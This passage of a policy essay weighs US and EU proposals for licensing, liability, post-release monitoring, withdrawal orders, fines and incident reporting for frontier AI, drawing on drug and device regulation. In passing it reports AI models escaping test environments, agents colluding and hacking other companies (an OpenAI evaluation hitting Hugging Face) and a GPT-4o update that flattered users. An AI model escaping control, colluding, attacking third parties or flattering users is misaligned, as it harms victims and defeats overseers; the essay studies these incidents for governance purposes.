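| Order of 2 June | The developer; the NSA only decides which models are covered | Up to 30 days before partners get access | Government tests | Nobody, since nobody can refuse | Release goes ahead | In force, voluntary |
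| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Before release or during use | Company tests and outside evaluations | Government | Release goes ahead | Private draft |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | The developer, once it has taken part in testing | Before deployment | Energy Department tests | Developer must show participation, not safety | Release goes ahead if the developer has complied | Introduced 2025, not passed |
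| Senate duty of care | Government, subject to court challenge | Before release | Proof of reasonable precautions | Developer for precautions; unsettled for a block | Unsettled | Unpublished; talks stalled |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Before release and after major changes | The model, training information and safety tests | Developer must generally follow recommendations | Release goes ahead after the deadline | In committee |
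| SAFE AI Act | Commerce secretary | Before internal use and release | Tests by government evaluators | Developer must meet standards | A block needs a decision by the secretary | Discussion draft |
| China's filing system | Cyberspace Administration of China | Before public launch, in practice | Company's own assessment against a standard | Company | Company waits, in practice | In force |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Before release | Tests by independent organisations | Developer | No release | Introduced 3 December |
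| Sanders-Casar | New federal department | Before development and before deployment | The department's inspections | Developer | No development or release | In committee |

The column showing what happens if the regulator does not respond distinguishes approval from the other arrangements most clearly. The American AI Security Act has the same weakness as the 1938 drug law, which let an application take effect if the regulator did not act in time. An NSA reviewer might prevent this as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, by repeatedly finding the application inadequate, but only if the agency had someone free to read it.

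The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar framework, in which CAISI would have to test every frontier model but couldn't block any, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. Such a requirement works only if the agency has enough staff to finish its reviews on time. Suppose five developers each release six models a year and a review takes one team 30 days. Two teams could finish about 24 reviews a year, so the other six models would be released unreviewed. Releases also bunch together. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

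If the law doesn't specify what happens when an agency misses its deadline, however, the agency can block a model by never answering. A sensible compromise would be to allow release to vetted customers after a missed deadline, or to give the developer the right to ask a court for a decision. Neither the public nor the developer would then bear all the consequences of an understaffed agency.

### The evidence behind the proposals

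Most supporters of these bills cite the same few events. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs justifies the SAFE AI Act by citing models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cites rogue agents that colluded with each other and compares inaction on AI with Congress's failure to regulate social media. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups also cited whistleblower accounts and complained that companies hadn't been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

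Other proposals are based more on what models can do and on warnings than on accidents. The June order responds to models that find and exploit software flaws much faster than people can fix them. Gottheimer's bill focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and radiological weapons. He argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill rely on warnings from researchers and industry leaders.

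The accidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of their models, but weaker evidence about whether an agency would have prevented them. A release gate like MONITOR's would not have applied to OpenAI's evaluation in July. Even the SAFE draft's tests before internal use might have come too late, because a developer would run evaluations like OpenAI's to qualify for internal use. The draft's embedded evaluators would have had a better chance of preventing the accidents if they had been watching the tests.

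The same gap appears in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Yet two of the bill's limits would each exclude OpenAI's accident. The bill leaves out incidents during structured testing, and it covers only systems offered to third parties, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

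### The case against licensing

Opponents argue that licensing would slow progress, protect the biggest companies, give foreign rivals the lead and require officials to judge things they don't understand. These claims are largely independent, and some are much stronger than others.

Licensing would slow some releases, and even short delays matter to developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called that delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, a 60-day review would also be very substantial, though a 30-day review would be shorter than the delay Anthropic chose.

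The main disagreement is over whether slower progress is bad. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to bring enormous benefits to medicine and science, and a delay would postpone those too. Supporters of licensing answer that the pace is the danger. In a September poll reported in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The poll helps predict what Congress might pass, but it doesn't show that a review would prevent more harm than the delay would cause.

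Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues that licensing protects incumbents. Responding to Amodei's essay, he said that rules for developers who can afford large legal teams let those developers write the rules and keep later entrants out. Anthropic has written a bill, so his claim that these developers write the rules is hard to dismiss.

The effect on small developers depends on the threshold. In the policy framework behind Anthropic's draft, the rules apply only to developers that train very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up like Argil would be exempt, but a small developer would face the barrier once it grew large enough to compete. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would equal 10% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million, but less than 0.1%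 for Anthropic at its current pace. This is a realistic worry because the 1962 drug law had a similar effect, though a levy that paid for small developers' tests would ease it.

Trump seems to have been responding to the objection about foreign competition when he got the June order's access period cut from 90 days to 30. Amodei estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. How quickly a licence would erode that lead depends on which stage it delays.

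Suppose the lead is eight months and every American model must wait 60 days before going on sale. If the developer trains its next model during the wait, each release comes two months late, and the lead in products falls to six months and stays there. If the developer must instead wait 60 days before training each model, and can do nothing useful in the meantime, the delays add up to eight months after four generations and the lead is gone. The objection is therefore much stronger against the development stage of the Sanders-Casar bill than against MONITOR.

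This objection also applies strongly to one of Amodei's own ideas. He wants a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model may help build its successor, Freedom Bunker reports, and Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. The delay would recur with every generation, although engineers could keep working with older models.

The objection is weakened by the fact that Chinese companies also need clearance before they can offer a chatbot to the public at home, and that a licence to sell in the United States would bind foreign sellers as well as American ones. Neither fact weakens it much if a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, or if the lead that matters is in models that governments use secretly. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls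 for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The claim that agencies can't judge frontier models is the strongest of the four. There is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, and METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a single scoring rule can change a test result. But the developer has to judge the same model with the same poor tests, and it earns money by approving the model, so it is not a better judge than an agency. Poor tests are an argument for approving models in small steps, with limits on their use.

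Le Pogam complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could switch it off. Several of the bills would give that power to the Commerce Department, which already decides on export licences for advanced chips. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), licensing records released that month showed that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The approvals followed a policy change for which Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for months.

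This suggests that a licence from a political appointee may depend on who has influence with the president, though the evidence comes from one department under one administration and concerns selling chips to China, not releasing a model. Anthropic's proposal to leave the decision to a judge guards against that, but a judge has no technical staff to help with a technical question. An agency would probably be a better protection if its leaders had fixed terms and had to publish their reasons, and if its decisions could be appealed to a court.

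### Transparency instead

Many opponents would rather make developers disclose more. According to LawAI, a legal research group, transparency in this debate means publishing a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and handles catastrophic risks, and a model card with each release, which gives information about the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with a House draft that would require a report by the time of deployment, covering matters such as intended uses, risk assessments and outsiders' involvement.

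Disclosure costs little and delays almost nothing. It also produces the records a later regulator would need, so it is a reasonable first step even for people who favour licensing. Its weakness is that it gives nobody outside the company the power to act on bad news. In September, OpenAI clearly and publicly described GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills, and it released the model that same month.

Even some developers now consider disclosure insufficient. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough", although they had felt like all that was possible. By the end of November, his outline for legislation included government authority to block unsafe models.

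### Liability instead

Liability appeals to opponents of licensing because it leaves the release decision with the developer, who knows the model best, and makes the developer pay for mistakes. A developer that always had to pay for all the harm its model caused would release the model only when the expected gain exceeded the expected harm.

The incentive fails when the harm is larger than the developer's ability to pay. If a disaster has probability p and does damage D, and the developer has assets A, it expects to pay

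p × min(D, A)

instead of p × D. Take a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, and a developer with $131 billion, the amount Anthropic had in hand. The expected harm is $10 billion but the expected payment is only $1.31 billion. The developer would come out ahead by releasing the model for a gain of $2 billion. In a bankruptcy, victims could also claim whatever the business was still worth, but a company whose model had just done $1 trillion of damage might not be worth much.

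In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to being catastrophes. In the example above, victims could never collect $869 billion of the $1 trillion. If developers cause 1,000 smaller accidents for every such disaster, adding $869 million to the damages for each accident would restore the missing incentive.

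If each accident did $10 million of actual damage, the punitive award would be 87 times as large, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards of more than nine times the harm will rarely be constitutional. The court setting the award would also have to know how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone has this kind of number, so the court would face the same problem as a regulator.

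Liability works much better for harms of the size seen so far. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, and OpenAI could easily pay for the damage. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would let victims of such hacking sue the agents' developers and operators. But even OpenAI took a week to link the attack to its own agents. A victim whose attacker was less forthcoming might never learn whom to sue, so these laws would work best if developers also had to keep logs and report incidents.

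Congress can combine approval with liability. The SAFE AI draft includes both a power to block and liability for unintended actions that a model takes against third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise treats liability for severe harm as a backstop to testing, and calls it the hardest part of the framework to define.

A law that requires approval for frontier models has to settle whether approval protects a developer from being sued. US law treats medical devices and drugs differently on this point. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most state lawsuits over a device's safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over a drug's warnings even though the FDA had approved the label. The drug rule suits frontier models better because reviewers will miss problems, and a developer that can still be sued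 has a reason to look for them.

### Congress in December 2026

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks on a duty of care had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. The Democrats then won both chambers, and from January they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

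Even with a majority, Democrats would need Republican votes to pass a licensing law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican senators. Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and overriding a veto with every member voting would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Of the three new bills, only the SAFE AI draft has sponsors from both parties, and it has one Republican sponsor.

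Republican support is still possible, though. Cruz, who took part in the stalled talks, said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. As of 4 December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas might reach a final bill. Lawmakers also disagreed about whether federal rules should override state laws, as Anthropic's draft would in part. The revised FRONTIER Act, whose main power is an emergency order, would leave stronger state laws in place, as would MONITOR and the SAFE draft.

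Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Sanders has said he will reintroduce his.

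## Watching products after release and withdrawing them

Even a strict licensing law would let some harmful models through, because pre-release tests miss certain kinds of harm even when people run them honestly.

Some harms are too rare for trials to detect. Merck tested its rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq on about 70,000 infants, because an earlier vaccine against the same virus had caused a dangerous bowel blockage. The trial found no increase in blockages. After RotaTeq went on sale, a study for the FDA estimated that it caused about 1.5 extra blockages per 100,000 first doses. Only half the infants in the trial had received the vaccine, so at that rate researchers would have expected about half an extra case among them.

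Other harms take too long to appear in trials, because no sponsor would run a trial for twenty years before selling a drug. From the 1940s, American doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens and early twenties.

A trial also can't show the effects of a use that nobody tested. The FDA had approved the diet pills fenfluramine and phentermine separately, but in the 1990s doctors prescribed them together to millions of people, a practice known as off-label use. In 1997 doctors reported heart-valve disease in 24 women who had taken the combination, and fenfluramine left the market within months.

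In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. For 71 of them (32%), the company later withdrew the medicine for safety reasons or the FDA issued a boxed warning or a safety alert. Only three were withdrawn, so most of the 71 still seemed worth having once doctors knew the new risk.

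Safety problems were about twice as frequent among medicines given accelerated approval, and also among those approved close to a deadline. The deadline result gives some support, from a separate set of data, to Carpenter's side of the dispute over hurried reviews, but it can't show that the hurry caused the problems.

Among medicines that had a safety problem after approval, the median time to the first one was 4.2 years. A developer that replaces its model every six months would be on its ninth model by then. Untested uses are also harder to foresee because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, methods for anticipating how people will misuse frontier models are still immature.

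### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale for more than four years after the first strong warning. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and it appealed mainly because it seemed gentler on the stomach than older painkillers.

In March 2000 Merck received the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with the older drug naproxen in 8,076 patients. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, against four taking naproxen. Merck said naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so nobody could rule this out. But to account for the difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, and aspirin had prevented only 44% in a large trial of American doctors.

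The journal article on VIGOR, published that November, reported 17 of the 20 heart attacks. The other three were left out because Merck had stopped counting heart attacks about a month before it stopped counting stomach problems.

In May 2001 Merck claimed in a press release that Vioxx had a favourable safety record for the heart. The FDA told the company in September that this claim was "simply incomprehensible" given the results of the VIGOR trial. The agency could not dictate the wording of a label at the time, so it had to negotiate with Merck, which took until April 2002. The new label described the heart findings but had no boxed warning. Merck kept promoting the drug, which brought in about $2.5 billion a year.

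The result that ended sales of Vioxx came from a trial that compared the drug with a placebo to see whether it could prevent growths in the bowel. Forty-six patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 taking the placebo. The trial's safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

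Merck acted within days of the placebo result, but it had enough data to be worried much earlier. *Pooled Analysis of Rofecoxib Placebo-Controlled Clinical Trial Data* (Ross et al., 2009) combined the company's own trials of Vioxx (rofecoxib). By June 2001, the combined trials suggested that the drug raised heart risks by about 35%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Outsiders could not have done the same analysis because they didn't have the data.

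Merck sold about $8 billion worth of Vioxx between June 2001 and the withdrawal. Its shares lost about a quarter of their value on the day of the withdrawal, and it eventually paid $4.85 billion to settle patients' lawsuits and $950 million to resolve a federal case over its marketing. These costs were large, but most were years away and uncertain when Merck had to decide whether to investigate the drug's safety further.

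### Sentinel

Partly because of Vioxx, Congress told the FDA in 2007 to build a system for searching medical records. After a pilot, the agency launched the full system, called Sentinel, in 2016. Insurers and hospital groups keep their own patient records but convert them to a common format. If the FDA suspects that a drug causes heart attacks, it sends each insurer and hospital group the same program. The program finds patients who have just started the drug and similar patients who have started an alternative, counts the heart attacks in both groups and returns the totals without the patients' full records.

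The RotaTeq estimate came from the pilot, which also examined bleeding with the blood thinner Pradaxa. Pradaxa went on sale in 2010, and the FDA soon received many reports of serious bleeding. The pilot's data showed 1.6 cases of stomach or bowel bleeding per 100,000 days of Pradaxa use, compared with 3.5 for the older drug warfarin. Doctors had probably been more willing to report bleeding when the drug was new. But the comparison did not adjust for differences between the patients, and a later FDA study of more than 130,000 older people found more stomach and bowel bleeding with Pradaxa than with warfarin, though less bleeding in the brain.

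Active surveillance can therefore be wrong too. But unlike waiting for reports, it lets the FDA count everyone who took the drug, including people it didn't harm, and repeat the analysis with better controls.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Medical devices provide some early evidence on what happens to AI products after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, a total of 182 times. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share for 510(k)-cleared devices in general. Most of the recalled devices had no reported testing on patients.

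Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They had roughly eight times as many recalls per device as other companies. The researchers suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may be part of the reason.

Being listed may make a company careless, but the finding has other possible explanations. Large listed companies sell scanners and monitors with a lot of hardware and software that can go wrong, and they sell more units, so someone is more likely to find a fault. They may also be better at looking for faults. A study that compared similar devices with similar sales would be more convincing. Until then, the finding is a reason to watch listed developers closely, including Anthropic once its shares trade, but it is not good evidence that listing causes carelessness.

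### Who holds the evidence about a model?

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue that governments should combine three kinds of data. For Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, they would be spread roughly like this:

| Data | What it covers | Who holds it | What the holder usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
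| Integration | Which products use Larch, with which tools and how heavily | The developer and the cloud companies that host the model | Copies on other people's computers |
| Application use | What people ask for and what the agents do | The company running the product, and often the developer | What happened after the session ended |
| Incidents | Injuries, thefts and break-ins | Victims, hospitals, police and attacked companies | Which model was involved and what instructions it had |

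Sentinel works because an insurer's files record both the prescription and the heart attack under the same patient number. Nobody has equivalent linked records for an AI model. In July, Hugging Face had the evidence of a break-in, while OpenAI had the logs of the agents responsible. If the attacker had been a model running on a criminal's own computer, the logs might never have turned up.

Developers do search the data they have. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that uses a model to summarise conversations, groups similar summaries and strips out private details, so that staff can look for patterns without reading individual chats. In November 2025 the company reported that it had detected what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It banned the accounts and notified organisations the group had attacked.

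The difficulty is that a developer mostly decides for itself what to search for and publish. Monitoring costs money, and finding a problem can cost much more. Merck was in the same position with its trial data.

Privacy is an obstacle to giving regulators the logs. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests intrudes on users far more than monitoring a training run does. A regulator could instead send its questions to the companies, as Sentinel does. Each developer would run the same search and return only counts, and a public auditor would check a sample to make sure developers had searched honestly.

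### One in a million

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and seriously harms one user in a million each week. That is 1,200 people a week, or about 31,000 over six months. Across 190 countries, it averages only about six people per country per week, so no hospital or police force would be likely to notice.

Adding up the cases worldwide would not be enough either. The world's suicide rate is about nine per 100,000 people a year. If the chatbot's 1.2 billion users were typical, about 2,100 of them would die by suicide each week even if it had no influence on anyone. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share of 1.2 billion users would be 1.8 million people. A developer can detect such conversations on a large scale, but counting them doesn't show whether the chatbot made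 those people safer or less safe.

Finding that out requires a comparison group, which developers are unusually well placed to create because they often give a new version to a random share of users first to see whether people like it. A regulator could require them to choose safety outcomes in advance and compare them between the same groups. Measuring harms that happen after people log off would require users to agree to follow-up surveys or to let researchers link their medical records.

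The European Union's code of practice requires much less than this. Its chapter on safety and security, which covers only the most capable models, requires developers that sign to monitor their models after release for signs that a risk has become unacceptable. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, watching public forums and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, but the developer chooses among them. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions. For their best models, they must update the safety report they send to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something important changes.

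That gives the AI Office regular information, which American regulators don't have. But the code doesn't create a common data format, let officials write the searches, or connect a developer's logs to medical records. It also focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it could easily fail to cover a chatbot that gave 1,200 people a week the wrong dose of a medicine.

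Monitoring may also get harder. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told AP that it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do.

### Taking a model back

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers faster than a company can recall a drug. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

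The flattery was easy to spot because people posted examples online within hours. If an agent left a security hole in one program out of 50,000, it might go unnoticed for months. Restoring an old version of the model can't repair the programs already written or recover stolen data, and it doesn't help if the old version has the same fault.

Customers can resist a withdrawal too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many subscribers protested that the company restored their access to the old model within days. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o for commercial reasons, not because of a safety order, but a developer might face the same anger if it withdrew a model that was harming a few of its most devoted users.

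Withdrawing a model is a problem for businesses that depend on it. If a hospital has built its records system around Larch, switching Larch off overnight could hurt patients. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists moving to a backup system or an earlier version alongside suspension and shutdown, and mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A regulator could go further and require developers to keep the last approved version ready to run, and to practise changing over to it before an emergency.

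None of this works once a model's weights are public. Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but it could not delete those already on people's computers. Unlike the remaining supply of a recalled drug, those copies can be duplicated indefinitely.

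A regulator could still ask hosting sites to delist a dangerous model and cloud companies to stop running it, which would make the model harder to use on a large scale. Ansari finds that controls on the platform running a model can keep working after fine-tuning has removed the model's own safeguards. These measures would do little against a capable group with its own chips, and Ansari rates none of the 20 control methods in his survey as adequate against a state.

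### Orders to withdraw

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can first open talks with the developer and make binding any commitments the developer offers. If the developer breaks the rules or ignores an order, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more.

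These powers apply only to the European market. If a model escapes from a developer's test network in California, the Commission may learn about it and fine the developer for breaking EU rules, but a sales ban in Europe would not stop the escaped model.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the US commerce secretary a broader emergency power to restrict or suspend a model's development, internal use or release on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power covers internal use, it could apply to accidents before any sale. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July, and it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring.

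The secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing it, but in an emergency the order could come first. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. The secretary would then have 30 days to decide. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding on the facts at that time.

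If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue the final order before the provisional one lapses. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. So if a short-staffed department misses a deadline, the model goes back into use, even if the case against it is sound.

By default, an order under the bill also covers versions of the model that somebody has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and later models trained largely on the original's output. However, it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded the weights could apparently keep using the model.

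The definition of catastrophe is a greater weakness. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives the threshold as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Vioxx probably hurt more than 88,000 people, but one at a time. A chatbot that seriously harmed 1,200 people a week would likewise never reach the threshold if each case counted as a separate incident.

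Critics also noticed that the government would learn about some incidents it had no power to act on. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that a model's escape from a test environment would be reportable even if it harmed nobody, while officials could act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Trahan outlined revisions on 19 November that would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. This would be a big improvement, since such an order could have been useful after the July attack without anyone having to prove that 50 people were about to die.

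The bill also contains a form of active surveillance. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to monitor them continuously and report at least every six months. If the verifier concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the government. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case for an emergency order. A verifier with good access might spot trouble long before a victim did. But the developer would choose the verifier, as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent. Those reports may reveal the problem, but they won't solve it.

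Under one clause, the emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop a president from improvising a shutdown to punish a company. But if the procedure proved too slow, no federal official could legally use a faster one until Congress changed the law.

The bill's prospects were poor by early December. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing and said a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But sponsors had not published the revised text by 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

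### Would the fines deter anyone?

A fine deters a company when the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. The maximum European fine is 3% of annual turnover, which is only about 11 days' revenue.

Suppose Larch would raise its developer's revenue by 20%, and the developer releases it 60 days early by skipping required tests. The extra sales are worth 0.2 × 60 = 12 days of revenue, slightly more than the maximum fine. If the developer has a one in four chance of being caught, the expected fine is less than three days' revenue. To cancel the gain, the fine would have to be 12 ÷ 0.25 = 48 days' revenue, or about 13% of turnover. If half the extra revenue went on computing and other costs, the fine would still have to be about 6.6% of turnover.

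For a fast-growing company, the maximum fine is even smaller relative to current revenue, because the Commission bases it on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic took in $4.59 billion in 2025, so the most it could be fined in 2026 is about $138 million, which equals 18 hours of revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. The limit will rise steeply in 2027, when the Commission can use the company's 2026 revenue.

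The fixed penalties in the American bills have the same weakness. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day under the FRONTIER Act and up to $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Broadband Breakfast. If a banned model brought in more than 11% of Anthropic's $184 million a day, its sales would exceed even the higher penalty. The FRONTIER Act's other sanctions are harsher. A court could order the company to comply, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could spend up to ten years in prison. But these sanctions apply only after the government has found the danger and issued an order, so they do nothing to discourage a developer from releasing the model too early.

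Withdrawing a product can cost its developer more than the fine. If a regulator took Larch off the market worldwide for 90 days, the developer would lose 20% of its revenue over that period, equal to 18 days of revenue. An order limited to Europe would cost much less, perhaps under four days' revenue if a fifth of Larch's sales were there.

Legislators could raise the fines, or base them on what the company earned from the violation instead of on the previous year's accounts. They could also spend more on detection. Raising the chance of being caught from one in four to one in two deters a developer as much as doubling the fine, and it also means somebody finds the dangerous model sooner.

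## Collecting reports of harm

A regulator has to know about a harm before it can withdraw the model or fine the developer. In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. All these rules depend heavily on developers reporting their own failures.

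### What a reporting rule has to settle

American device law requires manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report harm, according to MedTech Dive. Spreading the duty makes sense because manufacturers know how their devices work, while hospitals see which patients were hurt. Evidence about frontier models is similarly split between developers and victims. California's transparency act, SB 53, lets members of the public file reports but requires only developers to do so.

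A rule also has to define which events must be reported. Device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, and also malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. Of 4.4 million device reports in a study published in 2025, 65% described malfunctions and 0.3% described deaths, according to figures in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. If the FDA had required reports only of deaths and injuries, it would have received about a third as many. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, likewise want developers to report near misses, along with evidence that a model has dangerous abilities. The drawback is that a broader definition produces more reports, which are of little use to an agency that can't read the ones it already receives.

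The deadline for reporting an incident usually runs from when the company learns of it. A device manufacturer normally has 30 days from when any of its employees learns of a reportable event, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. This is fair, since a company can't report what it doesn't know, but it also rewards a company for not looking. A developer that searched its logs once a year could report an incident 370 days after it happened and still be on time. Regulators can prevent this by requiring developers to monitor their models. OpenAI itself asked California in August to add such a duty for training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

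Companies worry about who will read their reports. The FDA publishes device reports with patients' names removed, which let outside researchers check whether the reports arrived on time. Publication can also help victims' lawyers, so American device rules state that a report is not an admission of fault. The European Commission's reporting template for AI includes a similar statement, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

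Kolt and colleagues suggest giving commercially sensitive details only to governments, and sharing information about risks with independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive the risk information only if it contributed its own. That gives companies a reason to share, but a developer hiding something serious may choose to go without its rivals' reports.

Finally, employees need protection if they report what their employer won't. SB 53 forbids retaliation against "covered employees", those whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A programmer who happened to see in a log that AI agents were misbehaving might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who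 report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but a model can behave alarmingly without anyone breaking the law.

### How aviation gets people to confess

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

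The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff read each report, sometimes phone the sender for details, and remove anything that could identify the people involved before adding it to a public database.

When people report safety problems to NASA, the FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has no recent record of violations. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

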